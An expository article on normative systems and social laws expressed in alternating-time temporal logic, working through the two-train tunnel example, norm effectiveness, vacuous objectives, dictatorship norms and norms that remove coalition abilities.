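# Normative systems and social laws in alternating-time temporal logic

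## How alternating-time logic describes what agents can enforce

In the study of multi-agent systems, a social law is a set of rules that forbids agents from taking certain actions in certain situations, so that the system behaves as its designer intends. "Keep to the right" is a social law for drivers. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for describing what an agent or group of agents can bring about while others act at the same time. Computer scientists developed the two ideas separately in the 1990s. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge combined them in the mid-2000s in *Social Laws in Alternating Time*. In their approach, the designer writes the intended behaviour as an ATL formula and then looks for prohibitions that make the formula true.

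The need for such rules arises wherever several agents act at once in a shared space. What one agent achieves depends on what the others do, and actions that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, give the example of an automated warehouse in which fifty robots fetch and store products for different customers. Two robots that enter an aisle from opposite ends collide, though either could enter it safely alone. The designer of the warehouse wants to rule out the collision before any robot moves, without dictating every step of every robot.

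### Traffic laws and focal states

Moses and Tennenholtz proposed a compromise between central control and full independence. A central controller could choose all the robots' actions, but the communication and synchronisation required grow quickly with the number of robots, and the whole warehouse then depends on one component. Each robot could instead act independently and resolve conflicts as they occur, but this works poorly if conflicts are expensive or hard to resolve. Under their proposal, each robot plans for itself from a reduced set of actions, chosen in advance so that the plans of different robots are compatible.

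*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) was motivated by a project to fill a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody would want to rewrite the programs whenever a robot joined or left, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might end up negotiating at every step. A rule that each robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation, provided that every programmer obeys it.

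They applied the idea to a square grid of n rows and n columns, where a robot can move to a neighbouring point or stay put, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point. Their simplest traffic law works for robots without sensors. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed, snaking route that passes through all the points and returns to its start. All robots reach their destinations without colliding, but a robot may have to travel the whole route, about n² steps, to reach a neighbouring point. If robots can detect others one step away, a better law is possible. It lays a coarser network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a pattern of movement inside each block. When there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t units of time takes roughly t + 2n under this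 law, so a trip of length n takes about three times as long.

A law that forbade all motion would also prevent every collision, but no robot would get anywhere. To exclude such laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz designate some states as *focal states*, the situations an agent may need to get into. They call a law *useful* if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, the agent has a plan permitted by the law that is certain to take it from s₁ to s₂ no matter what the other agents do.

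Under that definition, each prohibition takes options away from the agent it binds, but it also makes that agent more predictable, which gives the other agents more plans they can rely on. At an intersection where any car may drive in at any moment, no driver has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing. Forbidding some of the entries makes such plans possible. Moses and Tennenholtz call finding the right amount of restriction the "golden mean" problem and regard it as the central problem in designing a social law.

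### The game model

A guarantee "no matter what the other agents do" needs a model in which the choices of different agents stay separate. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, supplied one. A *game model* consists of

- a finite set of agents, Ag = {1, …, k};
- a finite set Q of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a labelling, which fixes the propositions (basic facts such as "the eastbound train is in the tunnel") that are true in each state;
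- for every agent and every state, a non-empty set of available actions;
- a transition function δ, which assigns a next state δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) to each state q and each joint action.

A *joint action* is a choice of one available action for each agent, all made simultaneously. Since δ yields exactly one next state, an agent's uncertainty about the future comes entirely from the other agents' choices. If the environment can also interfere, the modeller adds it as another agent.

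Alur and colleagues call this a concurrent game structure. Van der Hoek and colleagues use a variant called an action-based alternating transition system, in which each action comes with the set of states where an agent can perform it. The variant differs only in how it records which actions are available. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) still uses the model and adds a cost that each agent bears for every action it has to give up. The transition table grows exponentially with the number of agents, which matters for anything computed from the model. If each of k agents has two actions in a state, the state has 2ᵏ joint actions, so the table for twenty agents has more than a million entries per state.

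The standard example in the literature on social laws comes from van der Hoek and colleagues and has two agents, an eastbound train and a westbound train. The trains run on separate tracks except in a tunnel, which has room for only one train. Each train is either away from the tunnel, waiting at its entrance, or in it, and each can *move* or *idle*. Moving takes a train from away to waiting, from waiting into the tunnel, and from the tunnel back to away. Idling leaves it where it is. This gives nine states, and the state with both trains in the tunnel is a crash. Both trains start away from the tunnel.

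Most of the interest lies in the state in which both are waiting. Its four joint actions lead to four different states:

| Eastbound train | Westbound train | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | both still waiting |
| move | idle | eastbound in the tunnel, westbound waiting |
| idle | move | eastbound waiting, westbound in the tunnel |
| move | move | both in the tunnel: crash |

The trains crash only if both *move* at once, so a driver, who controls only one train, cannot tell from the state alone whether moving is safe.

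### Strategies and outcomes

A *run* is an infinite sequence of states in which some joint action leads from each state to the next. A *strategy* for an agent is a rule that picks one of its available actions at every point of a run. Alur and colleagues let the choice depend on the whole history of states. For ATL formulas, however, whatever a group of agents can guarantee with memory, it can also guarantee with strategies that depend only on the current state.

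Any set A of agents is a *coalition*, including the empty set and the set Ag of all agents. Suppose each member of A adopts a strategy and the system starts in state q. The *outcomes* are all the runs from q in which the members of A follow their strategies and every other agent takes any action available to it at each step. If the eastbound train adopts "always idle", the outcomes from the initial state are all the runs in which it stays away and the westbound train goes round, stops or starts in any way available to it.

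### The language of ATL

An ATL formula starts from propositions and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It can also contain the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a coalition, followed at once by one of four expressions about time:

- ○φ, "next": φ is true in the next state of the run;
- □φ, "always": φ is true in the current state and in every later one;
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ is true now or in some later state;
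- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later point, and φ is true at every point before that.

"Eventually φ" is the special case "true U φ", so the formal definition needs only the other three operators. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ is true in a state q if the members of A have strategies that make φ true in the next state on every outcome from q. The clauses for □, ◇ and U have the same form. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ therefore means that A can guarantee the formula after it, whatever the other agents do.

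The guarantee is strong because "there are strategies" comes before "on every outcome" in this definition. A's strategies must work against every behaviour of the outsiders, including the behaviour they would choose if they knew those strategies in advance. The definition does not refer to what the outsiders want or are likely to do.

For two coalitions, the operator reduces to a familiar quantifier over runs. The empty coalition has no strategies to adopt, so its outcomes are all the runs from q, and ⟨⟨⟩⟩φ means that φ holds *on every run*. The strategies of Ag, the coalition of all agents, together determine a single run, and the agents can produce any run from q by varying them. Hence ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩φ means that φ holds *on some run*.

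An older language, computation tree logic (CTL), has only these two operators. Alur and colleagues illustrate its limits with a requirement from multiprocessor design: no processor should ever permanently lose access to a memory cell. CTL can express that, at every point of every run, *some* continuation exists in which processor a eventually reads the cell. This can be true even if a needs all the other processors to cooperate. The ATL version instead requires ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇read at every point, which means that a can eventually read the cell whatever the other processors do.

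This formula has one coalition operator inside another, since the outer "at every point of every run" is ⟨⟨⟩⟩□. Nesting of this kind is what allows ATL to describe abilities that agents keep, lose or acquire as the run proceeds. Focal states are a good example. If f and g are propositions that mark two focal states, the demand that agent i always be able to get from one to the other is

⟨⟨⟩⟩□(f → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇g).

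A law is useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense if it makes this true for every agent and every pair of focal states.

### Three formulas about the trains

A program can check whether a formula is true of a game model by working backwards through the states. For "always", it starts with the set of states where φ is true and repeatedly removes any state in which the coalition has no joint choice that is certain to keep the system in the set. For "eventually", it starts with the same set and repeatedly adds any state from which the coalition can force the system into the set in one step. The process stops when the set no longer changes, and the formula is true in the states the final set contains. The two-train system is small enough to check by hand. The trains are called E and W, and in_E and in_W mean "E is in the tunnel" and "W is in the tunnel".

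Take first the requirement that the trains never crash, on any run:

⟨⟨⟩⟩□¬(in_E ∧ in_W).

Eight of the nine states are free of a crash. The empty coalition chooses nothing, so a state remains only if all four of its joint actions are safe. Three states fail in the first round: the one in which both trains are waiting, and the two in which one train waits while the other is in the tunnel. Each of the remaining five has a joint action that leads to one of those three, so the next round removes them all. The formula is therefore false in every state, and a crash can always be reached within two steps. From the start, it happens if both trains move twice. A law for the trains has to prevent such crashes.

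Now let the eastbound train try to prevent the crash by itself:

⟨⟨E⟩⟩□¬(in_E ∧ in_W).

In each of the eight crash-free states, E has a safe action: it can idle if it is outside the tunnel and move out if it is inside. So no state is struck out, and the formula is true in all eight, as is the same formula for W. Each driver can therefore avoid the accident without the other's help, but the accident can still happen because neither driver is obliged to follow a safe strategy.

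The safe strategy at the start is also a useless one, since it amounts to never entering the tunnel. What the eastbound train needs is to get in while the other train is out:

⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W).

The calculation begins with the two states in which E is in the tunnel and W is away or waiting. It then adds the state in which E is waiting and W is away, because E can enter the tunnel in one step while W can get no further than the entrance. After that the set stops growing. The formula for E alone is false at the start because W can move twice and then idle in the tunnel forever, and E cannot get there before it. Together, the trains can make E move twice while W idles, so ⟨⟨E, W⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W) is true. CTL can express the formula for the pair but not the one for E alone. The demand behind focal states corresponds to the guarantee for a single train, which neither train has without a law.

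The formula ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that A has no strategy that guarantees φ. It does not follow that the other agents can prevent φ, though readers new to ATL often assume so. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) stress this point in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*. For example, when both trains are waiting, E cannot guarantee that they do the same thing in the next step, because W might do the opposite of whatever E picks. But W cannot guarantee that they do different things either, because E might match W's choice. Neither side may have control when agents choose simultaneously. In models where only one agent has a real choice in each state, as in chess, the other agents can prevent φ whenever A cannot guarantee it.

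### Measures of difficulty

The train formulas took a few lines of reasoning, but the designer of a large system needs to know how the work grows with the system's size. Computer scientists describe this growth with complexity classes, four of which recur in the theory of social laws.

A problem is in *P* if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Checking an ATL formula against a game model is in *P* when the model's transition table is written out in full.

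*NP-complete* problems are the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the standard conjecture is that no algorithm in P solves them. The classic example is deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula of ordinary propositional logic true. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the original problem of this field, finding a useful law for given focal states, is also NP-complete. Moses and Tennenholtz found such results partly encouraging, because a law can be verified quickly if the designer proposes it together with the plans it is meant to allow, and because the search for a law takes place before the system starts, when there is time for failed attempts.

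*Co-NP-complete* problems are the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "no" answer, given the right evidence. For example, one assignment that makes a propositional formula false is enough to show that the formula is not true under all assignments.

Deciding whether an ATL formula is true in some game model, rather than in a given one, is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for CTL. *EXPTIME* is the class of problems solvable in a number of steps exponential in a power of the input size. The hardest of them, the EXPTIME-complete problems, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

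## What a social law is and when it works

Without a law, the two trains can crash, and neither is guaranteed to get through the tunnel. In the framework of van der Hoek and colleagues, a social law is meant to solve both problems by prohibiting some of the trains' actions.

### Norms and their implementation

The prohibitions form a *norm*, written β, which is a function that assigns to every action α the set β(α) of states in which α is forbidden. Each action belongs to one agent, so the eastbound train's *move* and the westbound train's *move* are different actions, and a norm can forbid one while permitting the other.

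To *implement* a norm, the designer deletes the forbidden actions from the game model S, which gives a new game model, S†β. A joint action remains available in a state if the norm forbids none of its components there, and it leads to the same next state as before. The agents, the states and the propositions true in each state do not change.

Implementing a norm only deletes actions, so every run of S†β is already a run of S. A universal formula, which describes all runs, therefore stays true if it was true in S, whatever norm the designer implements. An existential formula, which requires only that some run has a certain property, can become false but cannot become true. A guarantee for a single train can appear or disappear, depending on whose actions the norm deletes. This is the trade-off behind Moses and Tennenholtz's "golden mean".

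Every norm must also be *reasonable*, meaning it leaves every agent at least one action in every state. Otherwise the system could reach a state with no joint action left and therefore no next state. No infinite run would start there, so every claim about "all runs" from that state would be vacuously true.

Van der Hoek and colleagues make reasonableness part of the definition, so a set of prohibitions that leaves some agent with no permitted action in some state is not a norm. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) instead attach a condition to each action, an ATL formula that must be true wherever the agent performs it. If the conditions would rule out every action an agent could take in some state, the law doesn't apply to that agent in that state, and the agent may take any action. This ensures that every agent always has an action available, but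 it can surprise a designer, because adding a prohibition can lift the others. For example, a driver who can only move or idle may do either if the rules forbid both.

### Objectives and effectiveness

A *social law* is a pair (φ, β) of an objective φ, which can be any ATL formula, and a norm β. The law is *effective* in S if

S†β, q₀ ⊨ ⟨⟨⟩⟩□φ,

where q₀ is the initial state and ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, once the designer has implemented the norm, φ is true in every state that the system can reach. The definition goes back to the mid-2000s, and Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, still use it when they relate social laws to their own logic of granting and revoking actions.

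The designer does not have to write "always" into the objective φ, because ⟨⟨⟩⟩□ already expresses it. If φ contains ⟨⟨E⟩⟩, that operator is evaluated in S†β, where the forbidden actions no longer exist. "E can guarantee" then means that E has a *lawful* strategy that works against every *lawful* behaviour of the others, so effectiveness presupposes that everyone obeys the law.

Checking a given law means checking one ATL formula in one game model. A designer who has an objective φ but no norm faces two further problems. *Feasibility* is the problem of deciding whether any reasonable norm β makes (φ, β) effective in S. *Synthesis* is the problem of producing such a norm or reporting that none exists, and it can take far more work than checking a proposed norm.

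Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws fit this scheme. Their objective is the conjunction of the formulas f → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇g for every agent i and every pair f, g of its focal states, so finding a useful law is an instance of synthesis.

### Preventing the crash

*Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, gives the full game model for the trains. The last four columns show the next state for each joint action, where E is the eastbound train and W is the westbound one.

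| State | E | W | Both idle | Only W moves | Only E moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | away | away | q₀ | q₁ | q₃ | q₅ |
| q₁ | away | waiting | q₁ | q₂ | q₅ | q₆ |
| q₂ | away | in | q₂ | q₀ | q₆ | q₃ |
| q₃ | waiting | away | q₃ | q₅ | q₄ | q₇ |
| q₄ | in | away | q₄ | q₇ | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₅ | waiting | waiting | q₅ | q₆ | q₇ | q₈ |
| q₆ | waiting | in | q₆ | q₃ | q₈ | q₄ |
| q₇ | in | waiting | q₇ | q₈ | q₁ | q₂ |
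| q₈ | in | in | q₈ | – | – | – |

The crash state is q₈, which the trains cannot leave, since wrecked trains can only idle. The simplest objective says that they are never both in the tunnel:

O₁ = ¬(in_E ∧ in_W).

Only three entries in the table lead from another state to q₈, one each in the rows for q₅, q₆ and q₇. The first norm, β₁, removes all three by forbidding E to move in q₅ and q₆ and W to move in q₇. This means that no train may enter an occupied tunnel, and the eastbound train gives way if both are waiting. The law (O₁, β₁) is effective.

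β₁ deletes six joint actions, although only three of them cause a crash. In q₆, for example, E could safely enter at the very moment W leaves. Bench-Capon, in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, explains why norms tend to overshoot like this. The designer wants to avoid a state but can only forbid actions, and an agent that picks an action does not know which joint action it will be part of. The norm therefore has to forbid any action that might lead to the bad state, including the occasions on which it would have done no harm.

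The second norm, β₂, is far cruder and forbids either train from ever moving. It is reasonable because both trains can still idle. The system stays in q₀ forever, so no crash occurs and (O₁, β₂) is also effective.

### Objectives that are true for the wrong reason

Van der Hoek and colleagues respond to β₂ by asking for more than safety. Their second objective, O₂, adds that a waiting train must be able to get into the tunnel without a crash. For each train i, this gives the clause

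waitingᵢ → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇(inᵢ ∧ O₁).

The ban on all movement, β₂, also passes this test, even though the clause is meant to keep traffic flowing. Under β₂ no train ever reaches the entrance, so "waiting" is false in the only state the system visits. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the clause holds.

Engineers who verify hardware and software call this fault *vacuous* satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) illustrates it with the requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request, which is true of any system where nobody ever makes a request. The paper cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. In the IBM researchers' experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design,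 the specification or the assumed environment.

If the suspect part occurs only once in the formula, we can detect the fault by replacing that part with "false", or with "true" if it stands under a negation, and checking the formula again. If the formula is still true, its truth did not depend on that part. In O₂, replacing "can get into the tunnel" with "false" turns the clause into "the train is not waiting". This is still true under β₂, so the original clause was vacuously true. Under β₁, which lets trains reach the entrance, the altered clause would be false.

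The focal-state objective has the same weakness. Shoham and Tennenholtz require a plan from every focal state, whether or not the agent ever reaches it, but effectiveness depends only on states reachable from q₀. If the agent starts outside its focal states and the norm keeps it outside, every clause of the objective is true even if the agent never makes any progress. The designer can prevent this by making the agent's starting position a focal state.

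The third objective, O₃, closes the gap for the trains in a similar way. It consists of O₁ and three clauses for each train i:

- awayᵢ → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇waitingᵢ
- waitingᵢ → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇(inᵢ ∧ O₁)
- inᵢ → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○awayᵢ

Each train must be able to get from away to waiting, from waiting into the tunnel, and from the tunnel back to away in a single step. Both trains start away, so the first clause applies immediately, and β₂ violates it because neither train can leave q₀.

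### Checking the third norm

β₁ does not satisfy O₃ either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon noticed that it allows a train to stay in the tunnel for ever, which would leave the other train stuck at the entrance. The third norm, β₃, therefore adds a ban on idling in the tunnel. The ban has to exempt q₈, where idling is the only action and forbidding it would make the norm unreasonable. Van der Hoek and colleagues state that β₃ is effective for O₃, which would make it effective for the weaker O₂ too. The model is small enough to check this claim by hand. These are the options that β₃ leaves:

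| State | E may | W may | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | move or idle | move or idle | q₀, q₁, q₃, q₅ |
| q₁ | move or idle | move or idle | q₁, q₂, q₅, q₆ |
| q₂ | move or idle | move | q₀, q₃ |
| q₃ | move or idle | move or idle | q₃, q₄, q₅, q₇ |
| q₄ | move | move or idle | q₀, q₁ |
| q₅ | idle | move or idle | q₅, q₆ |
| q₆ | idle | move | q₃ |
| q₇ | move | idle | q₁ |

The crash state does not appear in the last column, so O₁ is secure. The first clause holds because a train that is away may always move up to the entrance. The third holds because a train in the tunnel has to leave at once.

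The second clause is harder to check. The westbound train can enter at once from q₁ or q₅. In q₇ it has to idle for one step while the eastbound train leaves, and can then enter from q₁. The eastbound train can enter at once from q₃, and q₆ leads only to q₃.

The remaining case is the eastbound train in q₅, where both trains are waiting. β₃ makes E idle there but lets W choose. If W idles too, the system stays in q₅, and β₃ allows W to idle forever. E therefore has no lawful strategy that guarantees it will enter the tunnel. If both trains move at the start, they reach q₅ after one step, so the second clause is false in a reachable state. The claim is therefore mistaken, and β₃ is not effective for O₂ or O₃.

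Forbidding W to idle in q₅ as well repairs the law, because W must then enter the tunnel. The system then passes through q₆ to q₃ without any choice by either train, and E can enter at the next step. The rest of the table stays the same, so the extended norm is effective for O₃. It also gives E the guarantee that it lacked without a law, ⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W), which means that from the start E can make sure that it gets into the tunnel while W is outside.

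The error is easy to overlook because a train driver with right of way at an open tunnel would normally go in. Atkinson and Bench-Capon make a similar assumption when they discuss β₁: that trains leave the tunnel at the first opportunity. If the designer knows that the agents want to make progress, β₃ works well enough. But ⟨⟨E⟩⟩ requires that E can succeed against everything W is allowed to do. A formally effective law works even when the other agents have no interest in its purpose, provided they obey it, and β₃ does not meet that standard.

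Even the repaired law always makes the eastbound train give way in q₅, whereas Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed, for simplicity, that the same constraints apply to all agents. No norm that treats the two trains alike can achieve O₃. At the start it would have to let both move, since otherwise neither would ever leave q₀, and so both could arrive at the entrance together. In q₅ it would have to either let both move, which allows a crash, or make both idle, which leaves them waiting forever. Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic law for robots on a grid avoids this problem because robots approach a junction from different directions, so when two arrive at the same moment, the law can let the one travelling along a column go first.

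### Norms that leave no choice

A fourth norm, β₄, satisfies O₃ by fixing every step. In q₀ both trains must move, which takes them to q₅. There E must idle and W must move. In the next state, q₆, both must move, so that E enters the tunnel as W leaves it. In q₄, E must move out while W idles, which returns the system to q₀, and the cycle q₀, q₅, q₆, q₄ repeats forever.

Norms of this kind, which leave every agent a single option, are called *dictatorships*. They are reasonable, since reasonableness requires only one action per agent. They can also satisfy objectives that seem to be about freedom. O₃ requires that each train "can" reach the entrance and the tunnel, and β₄ satisfies this by forcing each train to do so. An ability in ATL is a guaranteed result, and the agent need not have any alternative. With only one run left, all coalitions, including the empty one, have exactly the same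 powers. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true for every A if φ is true on that run, and for none if it is not.

A rule can be a dictatorship even when its wording seems harmless. Bench-Capon suggests replacing the state-by-state list for the trains with a shorter rule, under which every train must move, except that a waiting eastbound train must idle unless the westbound train is away. The rule obliges W to enter the tunnel in q₅, so it contains the repair that β₃ needs, but it also removes every other choice. From q₀ the system goes through q₅ and q₆ to q₃, then repeats q₃, q₇, q₂ with both trains moving at every step. Each train completes a circuit in three steps, the fastest possible, compared with four under β₄. The rule works very well as a timetable, but a driver who needs to stop somewhere for repairs cannot obey it.

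The snaking traffic law for robots on a grid is also a dictatorship, yet it counts as useful under Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition because the definition requires a guarantee that each robot can eventually reach its destination, but doesn't set a deadline or require a choice of route.

### Requiring that an action stay legal

To protect a choice, the designer has to be able to mention it. Van der Hoek and colleagues add a proposition ℓ(α) for each action α, which is true when α is legal. Three of their objectives, O₅ to O₇, combine such propositions with the requirement that the trains never crash:

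- O₅ = O₁ ∧ ℓ(move_E) ∧ ℓ(move_W)
- O₆ = O₁ ∧ ℓ(move_E)
- O₇ = O₁ ∧ ℓ(move_W)

O₅ is infeasible. An effective law would have to keep both moves legal in every reachable state. Both trains could then lawfully move at the start and again in q₅, and they would crash.

O₆ requires an unconditional right of movement for the eastbound train alone, and this is feasible. The crudest solution keeps the westbound train away from the tunnel permanently. A milder norm forbids W to move in q₅ and q₇, so that it never enters while E is waiting or inside. It also forbids W to idle in q₆, so that W always clears the tunnel when E is at the entrance. Unlike β₁, this norm restricts only W. O₇ is feasible for the same reasons, with the trains exchanged.

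Requiring that an action be legal is different from requiring that an agent be able to achieve something. A legal action may not help the agent achieve anything, and β₄ gets both trains everywhere without leaving them any choice. A designer who wants a driver to have a real choice in a particular state can require both ℓ(move) and ℓ(idle) there. No dictatorship that passes through the state can satisfy both.

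Legality propositions also let an ordinary ATL model checker search for norms. The designer adds a set of extra agents, called controllers, which switch each ℓ(α) on or off, and changes the model so that an agent can perform α only while ℓ(α) is on. A strategy for the controllers then does the work of a norm. For an objective φ built from propositions alone, without ⟨⟨⟩⟩ or temporal operators, a suitable norm exists exactly if the extended model satisfies

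⟨⟨controllers⟩⟩□(φ ∧ ⋀ᵢ ⋁_{α ∈ Acᵢ} ℓ(α)),

where Acᵢ is the set of agent i's actions. The second half of the formula states that every agent always has at least one legal action, so reasonableness becomes part of what the controllers must achieve.

### A law is only as good as its objective

An effectiveness check tests a norm against a formula, but it cannot test whether the formula captures what the designer had in mind. Each of the trains' objectives can be met by a norm that somebody might regret. For example, a norm can satisfy O₁ and O₂ by keeping every train still, or O₃ by leaving nobody any decisions to make.

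Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured a similar gap in program verification. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier can prove that a program's results satisfy stated conditions. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their results. The worked example in the prompt, taken from an earlier project, had no such condition either, so the figure is stronger evidence of a weakness in the acceptance rate as a measure than of a weakness in the model. The team's own system required every program to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, on two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, which suggests that some of the specifications did not capture the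 task.

One way to find such gaps is to test a specification on cases it ought to reject. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports scores for specifications of a small text-processing function, based on deliberately altered versions of the program. An exact specification scored 0.94, a weak one 0.36, and an empty one, which the verifier also accepts, 0.09. The scores rank the specifications but do not show what is missing from them. For a social law, the corresponding test cases are bad norms, which can show what is missing. The ban on all movement shows that O₂ lacks a clause about trains that are away, and β₄ shows that O₃ lacks one about choice.

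## Using a law to remove an ability

Some objectives concern what particular agents are able to do. A city may want its ambulances to be able to park at the hospital whatever other drivers do, or want a group of reckless drivers to be unable to stage a race. ATL can express both objectives directly, and a law can achieve either one by deleting actions. The designer has to choose whose actions to delete, and a wrong choice can create the ability that the law was meant to remove.

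### Strategic permission and strategic prohibition

*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of objective. A *strategic permission*, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, requires that coalition A be able to force φ. A *strategic prohibition*, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, requires that A be unable to. Designers can join several permissions, or several prohibitions, with "and" and "or". In both kinds, φ describes only what happens over time and contains no coalition operator. The paper uses ATL\*, an extension of ATL in which several temporal operators may follow a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

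Their example of a permission is that ambulances should be able to park in their designated places at a hospital:

⟨⟨i⟩⟩□(readyᵢ → ○parkedᵢ), for every ambulance i.

In words, ambulance i can ensure that whenever it is ready to park, it is in its place one step later. A norm guarantees this ability if it forbids everyone else to park there. Such a norm removes the actions other drivers could use to block the ambulance and leaves the ambulance's own actions unchanged.

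Alechina and colleagues give the example of a prohibition that should leave a set D of juvenile delinquents unable to organise a road race, ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩◇race. Banning everyone from driving fast would achieve this, but it would also remove an ability the city may want each ambulance to keep, that of driving at 20 mph or more, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩□○fastᵢ. Banning only D from driving fast stops the race without restricting the ambulances. Because a new norm can defeat an old objective, they suggest joining the old objectives to the new one with "and" before searching for a norm.

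Using a law to remove an ability assumes regimentation, meaning the designer builds the system so that agents cannot break the norm, as when a computer admits only authorised users. It assumes nothing about the agents' goals or preferences. The designer often doesn't know these in an open system, where different organisations supply the agents, and may not know them for AI agents either.

A prohibition also needs a time at which it applies. Alechina and colleagues require the objective to be true at the start, whereas an effective law, as van der Hoek and colleagues define it, makes its objective true in every reachable state. In the two-train example with no law, the eastbound train E cannot guarantee at the start that it will ever be in the tunnel while the westbound train W is outside, so the prohibition ¬⟨⟨E⟩⟩◇(in_E ∧ ¬in_W) is true. But if E moves up to the entrance while W idles, E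 can enter at the next step whatever W does. A prohibition that holds at the start can therefore lapse later because another agent did not act in time.

Requiring ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ in every reachable state goes too far in the other direction. "Eventually" includes the present, so every coalition trivially guarantees ◇φ in a state where φ is already true. The requirement can then hold only if φ is false in every reachable state, which is the universal objective "φ never happens" in disguise. A designer who wants to limit A's power, without ruling out φ altogether, can use the objective

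¬φ → ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ.

If this is true in every reachable state, then A is never in a position to force φ before φ has happened.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

For an event φ and a coalition A, a designer who wants to "stop A from causing φ" might have any of four claims in mind:

- φ never happens: ⟨⟨⟩⟩□¬φ.
- A cannot force φ: ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ.
- The law forbids a member of A to perform some action α: ¬ℓ(α).
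- A does not want φ. No ATL formula expresses this, because a game model contains no preferences.

If φ never happens, no coalition can force it, but a coalition's inability to force φ does not mean that φ never happens. Suppose the residents of the street could block any race by parking across the road. D then cannot force a race, so the prohibition is true before the city passes any law. Races may still take place every night if the residents don't block the road. The formula means only that, for every strategy of D, *some* behaviour of the other agents avoids the race, not that they will behave that way.

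The same gap appears in the train example. Neither train can force a crash from a crash-free state, but without a law the two can still crash. Alur and colleagues state that, in general, a property holds on every run only if no component can violate it alone, but that this condition is not sufficient.

The first two claims coincide only for the coalition of all agents, since ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩◇φ means that some run reaches φ. A law that prevents any other coalition from forcing an outcome also prevents its subsets from doing so, but not necessarily its supersets. If D cannot force a race, no member of D can do so alone, but D and one other agent together might.

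Forbidding an action differs from removing an ability because the effect of an action depends on which other actions are available. Galimullin and colleagues have a separate formula, has(a, α), for "agent a has action α", and they show why it is needed with an example in which two robots carry an oxygen tank. The robots can move the tank only if both go in the same direction, and the patient's room is one step to the right. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 can only go left, so robot 1 can achieve nothing with *right* until someone grants the same action to robot 2. Conversely, banning α removes no ability if the agent has another action that leads to the same result.

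On the fourth claim, an agent may want φ and be unable to force it, or be able to force it and never try. A law that removes the ability does not depend on which is true. But ATL does not represent what the other agents want either, so it cannot rule out that they help A or fail to resist.

### Two robots and two aisles

A small example shows how these claims differ. Robots a and b approach the same block of shelves from opposite ends, and each must choose aisle 1 or aisle 2 at the same moment. They collide if they choose the same aisle. The symbol *harm* denotes the collision, and (1, 2) denotes the joint action in which a takes aisle 1 and b takes aisle 2.

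Robot a cannot force harm, because b might take the other aisle, and it cannot prevent harm, because b might take the same aisle. The same is true of b. Together they can force harm or prevent it, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩○harm and ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩○¬harm are both true.

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) uses it to prove that one side's inability to force an outcome does not mean the other side can prevent it, as the two waiting trains illustrated. Alur and colleagues use the same game, but their introduction treats "a cannot violate φ on its own" as equivalent to "the others can together maintain φ". This equivalence holds only when agents take turns.

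*Beyond Ability* (2026) calls a's position *full inability* because the agent can force neither harm nor its absence. The opposite is *full control*, the ability to force either one.

Suppose the designer closes aisle 2 to robot b, perhaps because b moves poorly there. Robot b must then take aisle 1, so a can cause a collision by taking aisle 1 and avoid one by taking aisle 2. This restriction on b moves a from full inability to full control. The table compares this law with others.

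| The law forbids | Joint actions left | Can a force harm? | Can b force harm? | Can harm happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | no | no | yes |
| aisle 2 to b | (1, 1), (2, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| aisle 2 to both | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes, always |
| aisle 2 to a, aisle 1 to b | (1, 2) | no | no | no |
| the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (1, 2), (2, 1) | no | no | no |

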